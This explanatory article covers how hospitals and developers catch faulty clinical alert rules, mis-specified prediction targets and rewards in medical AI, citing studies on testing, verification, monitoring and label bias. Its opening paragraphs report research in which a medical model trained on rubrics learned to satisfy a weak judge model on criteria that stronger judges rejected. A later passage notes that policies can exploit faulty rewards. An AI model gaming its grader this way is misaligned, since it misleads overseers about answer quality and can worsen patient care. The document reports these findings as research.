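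In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found two further weaknesses. The first was the judge, the model that checks the answers. They trained a medical model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had three stronger models review the criteria that the medical model had newly learned to satisfy, according to GPT-4o-mini. All three rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end. Often a criterion had two parts and GPT-4o-mini had accepted an answer that met only one. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

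The second was what the rubrics left out. Even when the stronger judge was used in training, models that compared answers without a rubric preferred those from the untrained version. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to missing criteria, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up points. Both probably contribute, because regrouping the same criteria helped but did not eliminate the problem.

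Covering more of a list can still be useful. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests models on tasks in electronic health records, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by a wide margin. The two reached wrong conclusions at similar rates, but GPT-5.5 looked up more of the record and covered more of the required items. Claude once said a patient was not taking a stomach-acid drug when the record listed one, a mistake that could affect treatment.

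Both studies of rubric training used language models to judge the answers, and neither followed any patients. The studies show that training on rubrics can raise a model's score while making its answers worse by other reasonable standards, but no one knows whether such training has made anyone's care worse.

### Endocrinologist or insurer

Better training would not settle whose purpose a model should serve. Isaac Kohane, who heads biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, described a short boy with low growth hormone and no clear cause. When a researcher asked GPT-4 to consider the case as a children's hormone specialist, it recommended growth hormone. When asked to consider the case as a health insurer's representative, the model gave a scientific argument for refusing the treatment.

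Both answers fit the role given in the instructions. Growth hormone might make the boy taller but is very expensive, and the medical facts alone do not determine how to weigh the benefit against the cost. Each instruction worked as its writer would have wanted, so there was no mistake to correct, as there is in an alert with a bad drug code.

Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kohane also tested how models choose between patients. He selected 200 pairs from 1,000 simulated cases and decided for each pair which patient to prioritise, defer or send to the emergency room. He then gave the same choices to GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. All three did well on straightforward pairs but agreed with him much less often on difficult ones, especially when both patients had urgent needs. Gemini's decisions were closest to his. Claude was the most consistent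 when asked the same question again, and GPT-4 sometimes contradicted itself.

After being shown examples of clinical decisions, GPT-4 became more consistent and agreed with Kohane more often, while Claude moved further from his decisions and from its own earlier ones. A hospital that tried to convey its priorities through examples would therefore need to check whether the examples had worked.

The experiment dates from 2024, so it provides little evidence of how consistent current models are. Kohane was also the only judge, and another doctor might have ranked the difficult pairs differently, so it is a weak test of which model is right. But it shows how hard the instructions are to write. "See the sicker patient first" leaves open whether to favour the patient in more danger or the one whom treatment would help more, the same choice between need and benefit that the designers of the UK's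 liver score faced. If the instructions don't settle that choice, the model will still rank the patients, using whatever priorities it learned in training.

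## How are faulty rules caught before and after they go live?

Hospital staff can read every line of a hand-written rule, which nobody can do with a language model's priorities. Staff can check the rule while experts are still writing it, before it goes live, and for as long as it runs.

Wright, Ash and colleagues (2018), in *Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts*, asked experts which checks hospitals should make. They gathered 72 practices from the literature, interviews and earlier research, and put them to a panel in a Delphi study, in which experts judge proposals over several rounds to reach a consensus. The first round, with 28 experts, cut the list to 47 practices, ranging from design and testing to monitoring and staffing. In the second, 25 experts judged how important and feasible each one was. The investigators describe the full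 list as an ideal, since many organisations lack the money and staff for all of it. Because the study recorded only expert opinion, it can't show how many malfunctions each practice prevents.

### From guideline to flowchart

Suppose a guideline contains the sentence "Screen young women for chlamydia every year." A doctor can interpret that, but software needs exact definitions. Someone has to decide which ages count as young, and whether an upper limit of 25 ends on the 25th birthday or the day before the 26th. "Every year" could mean once per calendar year or once in 365 days. The rule also needs a value set of chlamydia tests, so that a result from a urine sample counts as well as one from a swab.

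A flowchart makes the authors answer these questions:

```
Does the record say the patient is female?      no  → stop
Does the record hold a date of birth?           no  → ask staff to add it; stop
Has she reached her 16th birthday?              no  → stop
Has she reached her 26th birthday?              yes → stop
Does she have a result from the past 365 days
for any test in the "chlamydia tests" list?     yes → stop

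no  → suggest a test
```

In their collection of 68 malfunctions, Wright and colleagues recommend clear specification formats and say that flowcharts have worked particularly well in their experience. One advantage is that every question in a flowchart has two branches, so a reviewer can ask what happens to the patients on each. A written phrase such as "women aged 16 to 25" doesn't show that some patients have no date of birth recorded.

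The flowchart is one stage in a longer conversion. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* (Zhou, Karipineni and colleagues, 2012) describes four formats: free text, semi-structured text, a semi-formal representation and a formal one that a computer can run. Information can be lost at each step. Doctors who know the subject supply the content, software engineers build the systems that run it, and knowledge engineers work between them. At Partners HealthCare, the Boston group that included Brigham and Women's, the knowledge engineers were usually nurses, pharmacists or physicians themselves.

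Reviewers from different professions can catch such omissions. In the hospital project described in *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, pharmacists drafted each rule, then submitted it to a committee of pharmacists, physicians, pharmacologists and medical biologists. The committee agreed on the exact trigger, such as a blood potassium threshold, and on the alert's severity.

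Reviewing rules one at a time can still miss conflicts between them. Partners had ten separate tools for writing rules, and Zhou and colleagues found that one set of rules might identify diabetic patients by laboratory values and another by the diagnoses on the problem list. The same patient could then count as diabetic under one set of rules but not the other. Two other tools adjusted drug doses, one for old age and one for poor kidney function. Each rule was reasonable by itself, but when a drug appeared in both tools, a knowledge engineer had to decide by hand which rule should apply.

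### Test patients at the boundaries

Before a rule goes live, a tester can invent patients, write down what should happen to each, and check whether the software produces those results. The most useful patients are those just inside and just outside each limit, because a mistake in a limit changes the result only for patients near it.

The table below applies this to the chlamydia rule. All the test patients are female and have no chlamydia result on record. Three invented versions of the rule each contain one mistake, and the wrong results are in bold.

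| Test patient | Expected result | Lower limit mistyped as 10 | Upper limit set to "under 25" | Age limits written as exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 15 | No alert | **Alert** | No alert | No alert |
| Aged 16 | Alert | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| Aged 25 | Alert | Alert | **No alert** | Alert |
| Aged 26 | No alert | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| No date of birth | No alert | No alert | No alert | **Alert** |

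The mistyped limit was a real build error at one medical centre. Users found it after the alert went live, but a single 15-year-old test patient would have exposed it beforehand.

The subtler mistake, in the last column, is to show the alert unless the patient is under 16 or over 25. For every known age, this matches the correct rule. But if the software treats any comparison with a missing value as false, a patient with no recorded date of birth counts as neither under 16 nor over 25, so the alert appears.

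A tester who tried only a 20-year-old would have passed all three builds. Testing one patient who turns 16 tomorrow and another who turns 26 tomorrow also helps, because a rule that calculated age from the year of birth alone, as the breast screening software did, would usually get both wrong.

These tests can't reveal a wrong specification, just as a tester working from the incomplete list of heparins could not. If the clinicians wanted screening to stop at the 25th birthday but somebody wrote "16 to 25" in the specification, the faulty rule would pass and a rule that did what the clinicians wanted would fail.

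Testers can catch a wrong specification only if the expected answers come from another source. One approach is to ask a clinician who hasn't read the specification what should happen to each test patient. *Using Critiquing for Improving Medical Protocols* describes an experiment of this kind, in which researchers compared a paediatrician's actions in a set of newborn jaundice test cases with a published protocol. Reviewers can use disagreements to decide where to look for errors, though the doctor may be the one who made the mistake.

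Real patients' records can reveal problems that invented patients don't. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* describes a system that warns about interactions between drugs and laboratory results in kidney transplant patients. Its developers tested it on both real and invented patients. In the first round, it detected only 76% of the interactions because of bugs, and it gave false warnings in 4% of the cases without an interaction. The team fixed the bugs and kept testing until the system made no mistakes. If the later rounds reused the cases that had exposed the bugs, the final score is weaker evidence that the system would handle new cases correctly.

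A rule can also pass every test and then fail in the live system. Most of the organisations that Wright and colleagues studied had separate copies of their record software for development, testing and patient care. Several had to rebuild each rule by hand in each copy, which led to frequent discrepancies. Some prohibited testing in the live system, so their staff had no direct way to confirm that a rule worked there. In their earlier study of malfunctions at Brigham and Women's, Wright and colleagues recommend testing in the live system after any change to decision support and after major software upgrades. They also recommend that someone other than the rule's builder do the testing.

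### Formal verification of guidelines

Testing covers only the patients somebody thinks of, but for a rule as small as the chlamydia alert, a program could test every possible case. For female patients, there are only 244: each age from 0 to 120 plus a missing age, with and without a recent result. A treatment guideline is much harder to check because patients' conditions change over hours or days, and each change can lead to a different next step.

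Developers can formally verify a guideline by translating it into mathematical logic and proving that a chosen property holds in every case the translation allows. The European project Protocure tried this on two guidelines, as ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues describe in *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (2006). One, from the American Academy of Pediatrics, covers jaundice in healthy newborns, and the other, from the Dutch Association of General Practitioners, covers type 2 diabetes. Both had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Dutch family doctors used the diabetes guideline every day.

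Jaundice comes from a high level of bilirubin in the blood, which can damage a baby's nervous system. Many babies recover without treatment, but some need phototherapy, which lowers bilirubin by exposing the skin to light. The guideline is a ten-page document of text, tables and a flowchart. The researchers first rewrote it in Asbru, a language designed for medical protocols, as about 40 plans nested inside one another. In outline, the main parts of one plan look like this:

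```
PLAN        intensive phototherapy
INTENTION   bilirubin falls within 4 to 6 hours of starting
START IF    bilirubin is high enough for intensive phototherapy,
            or normal phototherapy has failed
ABORT IF    bilirubin is still that high after 4 to 6 hours
            and has fallen too little or not at all
ACTION      prescribe intensive phototherapy
```

Rules in the Arden Syntax also state a purpose, but only for human readers. Asbru states a plan's intention in a form that a computer can compare with the rest of the plan.

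The researchers then translated the Asbru plans into the logic of KIV, a program in which a person guides the computer through a proof. In a follow-up project, Bäumler, Balser and colleagues applied a more automatic method, model checking, to the jaundice guideline (*Verification of medical guidelines by model checking*, 2006). A model checker searches every situation that a simplified version of the guideline can reach, looking for one that breaks a stated property. The team left out exact timings to make the search manageable.

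They checked two kinds of property. Structural properties concern whether the plans fit together, whatever the disease. For example, a treatment that no baby could qualify for would be a structural fault. Medical properties came mostly from the plans' intentions, such as that bilirubin should fall after phototherapy starts.

Bäumler and colleagues let bilirubin and other measurements change arbitrarily, instead of modelling how a real baby responds to treatment, to check whether the guideline prescribed an adequate response to anything that might happen. No guideline can guarantee that phototherapy will work, but a checker can establish whether the guideline always prescribes a sensible next step when the treatment fails.

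Protocure found anomalies in both guidelines. Ten Teije and colleagues report that a panel of medical experts judged the problems serious. The project's web page, *Project objectives*, says only that the experts considered some of the anomalies medically relevant. The researchers would have counted even several trivial errors as a success. Still, finding any relevant faults in two well-regarded guidelines suggests that ordinary medical review misses some.

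Like the proofs, the translation also exposed flaws, because it required a precise meaning for every phrase. Guideline authors sometimes leave a phrase vague on purpose so that hospitals can adapt it, and ten Teije and colleagues recommend that they say so. A hospital can probably find some of these flaws by drawing a careful flowchart, without proving anything.

A proof has the same weakness as a test, because somebody has to choose the property to check. If nobody states that a jaundice guideline should protect premature babies, the computer will not check for it. The proof also applies to the formal translation of the guideline, which may differ from what the guideline's developers meant. Few people can do this work. *Checking the Quality of Clinical Guidelines using Automated Reasoning Tools* (2008), a later paper on a diabetes guideline, identifies the gap between guideline developers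 and the formal knowledge that verification requires as one of the main remaining challenges.

### How hospitals discover faults in live rules

Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions that Wright and colleagues collected. Reviews of firing data (records of how often each alert appeared) revealed 17. Testing revealed five, and comments that clinicians typed when overriding alerts revealed another five. Staff discovered the other four by looking at how often doctors used the drugs and tests in a rule, while demonstrating a system, or while investigating something else.

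These numbers probably understate the value of testing, partly because the investigators left out most faults that hospitals had caught before release. They overstate how well firing data works in ordinary practice, because the investigators searched several hospitals' alert counts themselves. In their earlier survey of 29 chief medical information officers, 24 had learned of malfunctions from users, 14 had noticed one while using the system, and six had found one in performance reports. None of the officers was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

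Override comments are useful because clinicians often explain exactly what is wrong. In one emergency department, doctors kept dismissing an alert that suggested insulin, with comments such as "Patient already received insulin." A researcher who read the comments found that the rule missed some earlier doses.

*Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) reports eight malfunctions in a single alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, even though researchers were watching it closely. Most were conceptualization or build errors. The team traced the causes mainly through feedback from clinicians and by reviewing patients' charts. Chart review takes far more time than looking at a graph.

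### Counting alerts

Users are good at noticing alerts that make no sense. At Brigham and Women's, programmers once tidied the code that processed reminders, which should have had no visible effect. The system then generated about 1.24 million alerts instead of about 381,000. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders to order mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. Many users complained immediately.

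The hospital's alert for lead testing in two-year-olds stopped appearing in 2009, and nobody complained. Somebody had added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident, one about the patient's sex and one about smoking. Neither condition listed which values to accept, so the software evaluated both as false for every child. The fault lasted 850 days, and Wright and colleagues estimate that 176,708 alerts failed to appear. Doctors had little reason to suspect a gap because they still regularly saw similar alerts for children aged one, three and four.

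The investigators found the fault by plotting the daily count for all 201 active alerts and looking for odd shapes. They had trouble working out what had happened because the log in which staff recorded their changes had no entry for this rule since 2006, and an automatic log was also faulty. They eventually restored old backup tapes and compared the rule before and after the change. If the engineer meant to edit a different rule, as the investigators suspect, the hospital would have tested only that one. Rerunning the tests for every other rule, which software engineers call regression testing, would probably have caught the mistake immediately.

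For both the lead alert and the amiodarone alert, the investigators estimated the expected number with an equation of this form:

```
expected alerts on a given day = a + b × date + c × weekend
```

Here a is a starting level, b is the usual growth per day, and c is the change at weekends.

A hospital can automatically compare expected and actual alert counts. One hospital used an outside service to judge whether orders for scans were appropriate. For four days, a connection fault kept the service's results from reaching the record system. No doctor complained, but automated monitoring detected that an alert had gone from more than 1,000 appearances a day to none.

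A gradual decline, like that of the amiodarone alert, is harder to catch. Suppose the monitoring software warns staff when an alert's weekly count drops to half of the previous week's. If the count falls by 1% every week, the software will never warn anyone, even though the weekly count will be 41% lower after a year. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier would reveal the decline, but it would also flag many harmless changes, such as a clinic moving to another building.

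Monitoring also has trouble catching rules that never worked, because their alert counts have no normal level to drop from. More than half of the 68 malfunctions were present from the start. To catch these, a hospital needs an independent estimate of how many patients should trigger the alert. For the chlamydia rule, an analyst could count the women of the right age who visited without a recent result and compare that number with the alerts shown. This requires a data warehouse, a database that combines records from different systems. The experts in the Delphi study concluded that the most robust processes depend on one.

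When a count changes, the graph doesn't show why. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff in the Mayo Clinic's hospitals during the first half of 2023. They looked for points where an alert's frequency at least doubled or fell by at least half. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, and three of those had become much more frequent.

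One of the three alerts warned staff when a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions. A panel of more than 30 experts did not recognise the alert, and technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. The researchers then learned from interviews that the Mayo Clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at about the time the alert began firing more often. Their method is better suited to alerts that fire too often, like this one, than to alerts that fail to fire, because they started with the alerts that staff overrode most often.

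### When the codes change

Drug and laboratory codes change often, and the people who change them usually don't maintain the alerts. In many hospitals, the pharmacy controls the drug dictionary and the laboratory controls the list of tests.

National and international code lists change too. SNOMED CT, which more than 80 countries use, contains over 378,000 clinical concepts. By December 2025, its editors had retired 38,888 concepts as duplicates, 32,800 as ambiguous and 9,041 as outdated, according to Lee, Minshall and Lau (2026) in *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*. If a hospital's value set still contains only the retired concept from a duplicate pair, a rule that uses the set may miss patients whose doctors record the active one. SNOMED's owner runs more than 200 automated checks on each release, but they look for faults in the code list and can't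 show whether a particular hospital's alerts still work.

The most direct protection is an index of which rules use which codes. With one, the person who changed amiodarone's code from 40 to 7099 in the drug dictionary could have first looked up 40 and found the thyroid alert. Wright and colleagues recommend software that does this lookup automatically and also covers order sets and documentation templates. They hold hospitals responsible for their own rules but want the companies that sell record systems to supply such tools, since few hospitals could build their own.

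An index doesn't help with a new code that no rule mentions yet, such as the one for the carbamazepine brand Equetro. An analyst found that omission by checking how often doctors prescribed each drug named in the hospital's rules. Prescriptions for Tegretol-XR had dropped suddenly when Equetro entered the dictionary. This check can reveal a problem before the number of alerts visibly changes, because the carbamazepine alert, like the amiodarone one, covers only patients who have taken the drug for a year.

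### Reporting errors across hospitals

The same kinds of malfunction occur in different hospitals and with different record systems, so hospitals can learn from one another's faults. But they seldom publish reports of them. When Wright and colleagues looked for earlier reports resembling their four cases at Brigham and Women's, they found only two, both more than 20 years old.

ECRI, an American patient safety non-profit, has collected reports of problems with medical devices since 1972. In August, Taylor (2026) reported in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* that ECRI's reporting network now also covers AI. According to ECRI, clinicians and hospitals can report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error, including errors caught before they reached a patient. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report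 and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they publish a hazard report for manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

ECRI says American healthcare has no central system for tracking how often AI tools give wrong or misleading output. It surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had come across AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small, and these percentages are shares of respondents, so they do not give an error rate for any tool.

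Another 35% of respondents were unsure whether they had seen a wrong or misleading output, and a reporting network can't collect errors that nobody recognises.

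## How do developers check that a target or reward is the right one?

A wrong target variable is harder to notice than a faulty alert, because the model can still pass every ordinary accuracy test. Developers have to look for it deliberately, which takes the least effort before they train the model.

### Writing down the ideal target

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure that grew out of work with hospitals, insurers and regulators. For each algorithm, staff write down the ideal target, which is what the algorithm should predict to help with a particular decision, and the actual target, which is the variable it predicts.

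Even the actual target can be hard to identify. In their example, the head of a health team calls a piece of software a "risk engine" and, when asked which variable it predicts, says it predicts risk. According to the developer's promotional material, "risk" means medical costs over the next year. To find the ideal target, staff ask what the team does with the score. The team uses it to offer extra help to patients whose health is likely to get worse, so the ideal target is a need for care that extra help could meet.

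Obermeyer and colleagues give other examples:

| Algorithm | Ideal target | Actual target | Why they may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage score | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient will probably use | Equally urgent patients use different amounts of care, depending on race and insurance |
| Prediction of missed appointments | Patients who choose not to come | Any missed appointment | Some patients have no way to get there |
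| Mobility score for planning discharge | Inability to live at home without help | Physical mobility | Poor mobility is a bigger obstacle for people with little money |
| Prediction of new disease | The start of the disease | A diagnosis code on a bill | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital and the insurer |

Developers can make this comparison without data. For the UK's liver score, it would have put "years of life gained" next to "days gained within five years", the mismatch that a patient group pointed out in 2015. But it only reveals differences that somebody thinks of, and it doesn't show how much they matter.

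### Testing the score against other measures

Obermeyer and colleagues recommend measuring a mismatch with a simple chart that plots patients' average health at each score, with a separate line for each group of patients. If the lines separate, patients with the same score have different needs depending on their group. For the care-management algorithm that predicted cost, the lines nearly coincided when the chart showed cost but were clearly apart when it showed chronic conditions.

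No single variable fully measures need, so the analyst repeats the chart with others, such as cholesterol or kidney function. Agreement among several is better evidence than any one alone.

The right measure depends on the decision. At one academic medical centre, researchers tested the triage score used to decide which emergency patients a medical team assesses first. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and the researchers translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes. They concentrated on missed cases because a long wait with a critical condition can be fatal, while an unnecessary early assessment does little harm. The score was much better at identifying critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients.

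Sometimes developers have to collect the measure they need. A model for finding people with high blood sugar may count everyone without a test as normal, and so miss those who can't get to a doctor. One organisation trained its model only on patients who had been tested, then applied it to the rest. It planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients at highest risk, and the results would also show whether the predictions were right.

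Developers can also count how many people a model selects from each group, which requires no labels. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* suggests that such a check might have exposed the care-management problem before the algorithm was used. Counting the residents on Stanford's vaccine list would have worked the same way. A difference between groups doesn't prove there was a mistake, though, since one group may need more care.

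Testing against the wrong measure can do harm. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, trained a model to predict cost on a synthetic version of the care-management data. At the same score, White patients cost more than Black patients, and a developer might think this was the bias to fix. When the researchers added race to the model's inputs, costs evened out at the score where doctors begin to consider a patient for the programme, but the gap in chronic conditions widened. Their method for finding a biased label needs at least one measure that is equally accurate for both groups, and they leave open how to find one without such a measure.

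*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a quick way to compare possible labels before training the full model. The researchers took 1,024 records, half from Black patients and half from White patients, and trained a small neural network to compress and reconstruct them. From its errors, they estimated how many records it would need to learn each group. If a label picks out similar patients in both groups, the two estimates should be close. Among patients labelled high-risk by total cost, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. With chronic conditions as the label, there was no statistically significant difference. A developer can use this check to spot a label that picks out different kinds of patients in each group, but it would miss a label that picked the wrong patients equally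 in both.

### When leaving out information helps

Developers usually give a model all the information they have, assuming it will ignore whatever is useless. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that this can backfire when the label is biased.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on spending because it wants to know how much care patients need. It has equal numbers of patients who live nearby and far away, all with three recorded illnesses. Those who live far away see doctors less often, so they cost less and probably have other illnesses that nobody has diagnosed. These averages are invented:

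| | Lives nearby | Lives far away |
|---|---|---|
| Care needed | $8,000 | $9,000 |
| Spending (the label) | $8,500 | $6,500 |
| Prediction using distance | $8,500 | $6,500 |
| Prediction without distance | $7,500 | $7,500 |

The model that uses distance predicts spending perfectly but ranks the patients in the wrong order. The model without distance gives every patient the same score, which is also wrong but closer to the truth on average. Its errors are $500 and $1,500, compared with $500 and $2,500 for the model that uses distance.

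Including distance makes the predictions worse here because, among patients with the same recorded illnesses, those who live nearby tend to have higher spending but lower need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, leaving out any feature with this pattern improves predictions of the true outcome. If the label's errors are random, the usual advice to include more information holds.

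They tested the idea on the synthetic care-management data. One model predicted future cost from 150 facts about each patient. Another used only the 128 facts that described current health, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. The researchers checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. For every number of places in the programme, the smaller model found more of these patients and selected more Black patients.

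A developer can calculate how a feature relates to the label, but usually doesn't know how it relates to the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome in a small sample, which may be enough to choose features even if it is too small to train a model. If a better label is available for everyone, training on it is more direct.

### Changing one fact about a patient

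Developers can examine what a trained model has learned. In an interpretable model, such as a points score or a short list of rules, a clinician can read the effect of each fact and question any effect that looks implausible. Doctors used this kind of review to catch the rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients.

When nobody can read a model, a tester can invent two patients who differ in one respect and compare their scores. For the liver score, the two patients might have the same blood test results and diagnosis but be 30 and 60 years old. If the younger patient appears to gain much less from a transplant, someone should investigate the reason. Sarah Meredith could make such a comparison once she found the online calculator.

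The tester has to choose the change carefully. If she removes the asthma diagnosis from an invented patient but leaves an inhaler on the medication list, the model may still treat the patient as asthmatic, which would make asthma's effect on the score look smaller than it is. If she lowers a patient's age to 30 but leaves 35 years of smoking on the record, the patient is impossible and the score means little.

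Inspecting a model works best when a wrong target produces a strange effect, but often it doesn't. Someone inspecting the care-management model would have seen that diabetes and kidney failure raise predicted cost, as they should. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that people often mistake target specification bias for a transparency problem, although it affects both readable and unreadable models.

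### Varying the weights in a reward

A reward function can have the wrong parts, like any target, but it can also give the right parts the wrong weights. Zhao argues that developers should make testing the weights a main part of their analysis, by changing them, retraining the policy and seeing which treatments change. If small adjustments produce a very different policy, Zhao says, the study has found a specification problem, not the best policy.

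In the invented discharge example, the software began sending the patient home early once the penalty for each extra day passed 2 points. With a penalty of 3 points, it would keep a patient for two more days only if that raised the chance of survival by more than 3 percentage points. Doctors can say whether they would send that patient home, even if they have no opinion about the number of points.

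Developers can also compare kinds of reward. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that a reward based only on survival is simple and less likely to be misspecified, but gives so little feedback that learning is inefficient and estimates of a policy's value become less reliable. Other sepsis researchers have rewarded improvements in organ function. One policy trained this way recommended lower doses of fluids and vasopressors for severely ill patients, even though its reward had a sound clinical basis.

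The low doses may have come from the hospital records rather than the reward, because the records contain few very sick patients who went untreated. Training on the same records with several rewards would help to distinguish these causes. If the low doses appear under every reward, the records are the more likely cause.

Changing the weights can't reveal that the reward leaves something out. If no term in the reward measures survivors' quality of life, the policy could stay the same under every set of weights and still be wrong.

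### Penalties and bans

Some treatments should be unavailable whatever the expected benefit. A developer can discourage them with a penalty or remove them from the options:

```
penalty:  subtract points from forbidden treatments,
          then choose the treatment with the highest value
ban:      remove forbidden treatments,
          then choose the treatment with the highest value
```

Suppose three patients with serious infections have each had a life-threatening reaction to penicillin. Software estimates that 90% of such patients would survive with penicillin and fewer with the best alternative. Survival is worth 100 points and death −100, so a 90% chance of survival is worth 80.

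| Estimated survival with the alternative | Value of penicillin | Value of the alternative | Choice with a 30-point penalty | Choice with a 100-point penalty | Choice with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 60 | Alternative | Alternative | Alternative |
| 60% | 80 | 20 | **Penicillin** | Alternative | Alternative |
| 30% | 80 | −40 | **Penicillin** | **Penicillin** | Alternative |

For the second patient, the 30-point penalty lowers the value of penicillin to 50, which is still more than 20. Researchers added a penalty of this size to the AI Clinician for dangerous doses. A 100-point penalty protects the second patient but not the third.

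The 90% estimate is also the least reliable number in the example. Doctors almost never give penicillin to people with this allergy, so the figure comes from patients who could take it safely. Software that weighs a penalty for breaking a rule against the expected benefit will tend to break the rule when it most overestimates the benefit.

In this example, a penalty above 200 points would always work, because no two treatments can differ in value by more than 200 points. Choosing a large enough penalty is harder in real systems, where rewards can build up over many steps and estimates for rare treatments can be far too high. Developers may also limit extreme rewards to keep training stable, which could remove most of a large, rare penalty.

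The software also applies bans literally, so an error in a patient's allergy record can make it withhold the best drug. Bans therefore suit treatments that doctors would never want the software to choose, and other risks are better handled through the reward. Zhao also warns that constraints limiting only the average amount of harm still allow an occasional severe violation.

A ban also doesn't fix errors elsewhere in the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) points out that software can satisfy every safety constraint while exploiting a faulty reward. For example, a policy might never prescribe a forbidden drug but still send patients home too early.

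### Learning the objective from doctors

If developers struggle to write down what doctors want, they can try to infer it from what doctors do. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the doctors' treatment decisions and looks for a reward that would explain them:

```
1. guess a reward
2. find the best policy for that reward
3. compare the policy with what doctors did
4. adjust the reward to bring the two closer, then repeat from step 2
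```

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) used this approach for decisions about sedating intensive-care patients and taking them off ventilators. They worked from records of treatment they described as "presumably optimal".

The emergency doctors in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study gave too much weight to chest pain when deciding whom to test for a blocked artery. Software designed to treat their decisions as correct would infer that a blockage matters more in a patient with chest pain, so it would miss the same patients the doctors missed.

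Several rewards can also explain the same behaviour. If doctors take patients off ventilators only in the morning, that may be because patients do better then or because more staff are on duty. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. Researchers add assumptions to choose between rewards, but they can't confirm those assumptions from the records.

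Preference learning asks for less. Someone compares two patients' courses of treatment and says which went better, and the software looks for a reward that gives the better course a higher total. The usual formula turns the totals, A and B, into a probability:

```
probability that A is better than B = eᴬ ÷ (eᴬ + eᴮ)
```

If patients A and B have equal reward totals, the predicted probability that a doctor will judge A to have done better is 50%. If A's total is one point higher, the probability is 73%, and if it is three points higher, 95%. Training adjusts the reward until these probabilities fit the doctors' comparisons. A doctor can judge that one patient did better than another without claiming that either received the best treatment, so the reward need not copy every decision. But comparing thousands of patients takes a lot of doctors' time.

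### A reward from discharge summaries

Doctors already describe how treatment went when they write a summary at the end of a hospital stay. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used these summaries as a source of preferences. They took 25,370 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital and had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, give each patient's course a score:

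| Score | Course |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed |
| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting problems, such as new permanent dialysis |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

This reward distinguishes a patient who needs dialysis for life from one who leaves in good health, which a reward based only on survival does not. The language model also rated how informative each summary was about sepsis treatment, so that uninformative summaries would count for less. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries. Their agreement was 0.910 with the language model and 0.917 with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement.

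The researchers turned the scores into pairs of better and worse courses, learned a reward from them and trained a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors. They trained other policies in the same way with standard rewards, including one for survival alone. To compare the policies, they measured how far doctors' treatment had differed from each policy's advice and how the patients had fared, adjusting for age and how ill patients were at the start. They could not fairly compare total rewards because each policy had a different reward.

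Patients whose treatment differed more from the new policy did worse. Each standard deviation of difference was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive without organ support in the first week and about 62% higher odds of death. The association with days alive without organ support was stronger than for any other policy. For the policy trained on survival, the odds of death were about 65% higher. The pattern was similar but weaker among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

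Judging a policy on outcomes other than its own reward improves on much earlier work, but the outcomes weren't fully separate from the reward. One was where patients went after leaving hospital, which appeared in the summaries given to the language model. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that their results are associations. As with the AI Clinician, a policy that recommends modest doses can look good because patients who get worse receive larger ones. Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start does not remove this problem. The researchers included a random policy, which showed only weak associations, but a policy of giving no drugs would have been a harder test.

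They also varied the doses while holding severity of illness roughly constant, to see how the reward changed. It penalised high doses in the least ill patients and scored moderate treatment above minimal treatment in the sickest. Doctors would probably find this pattern reassuring, though it could partly reflect which patients had received high doses.

The five scores involve value judgements. They rank a long, hopeless decline above a sudden death that doctors might have prevented, which makes sense for reviewing the quality of care, but many patients would not prefer the long decline. Training also gives the step from death to survival with severe problems the same weight as the step from partial to good recovery. If doctors' summaries play down complications or describe some groups of patients more favourably, the reward can reflect those biases. Agreement between clinicians and the language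 model does not rule this out, because both used the same summaries.

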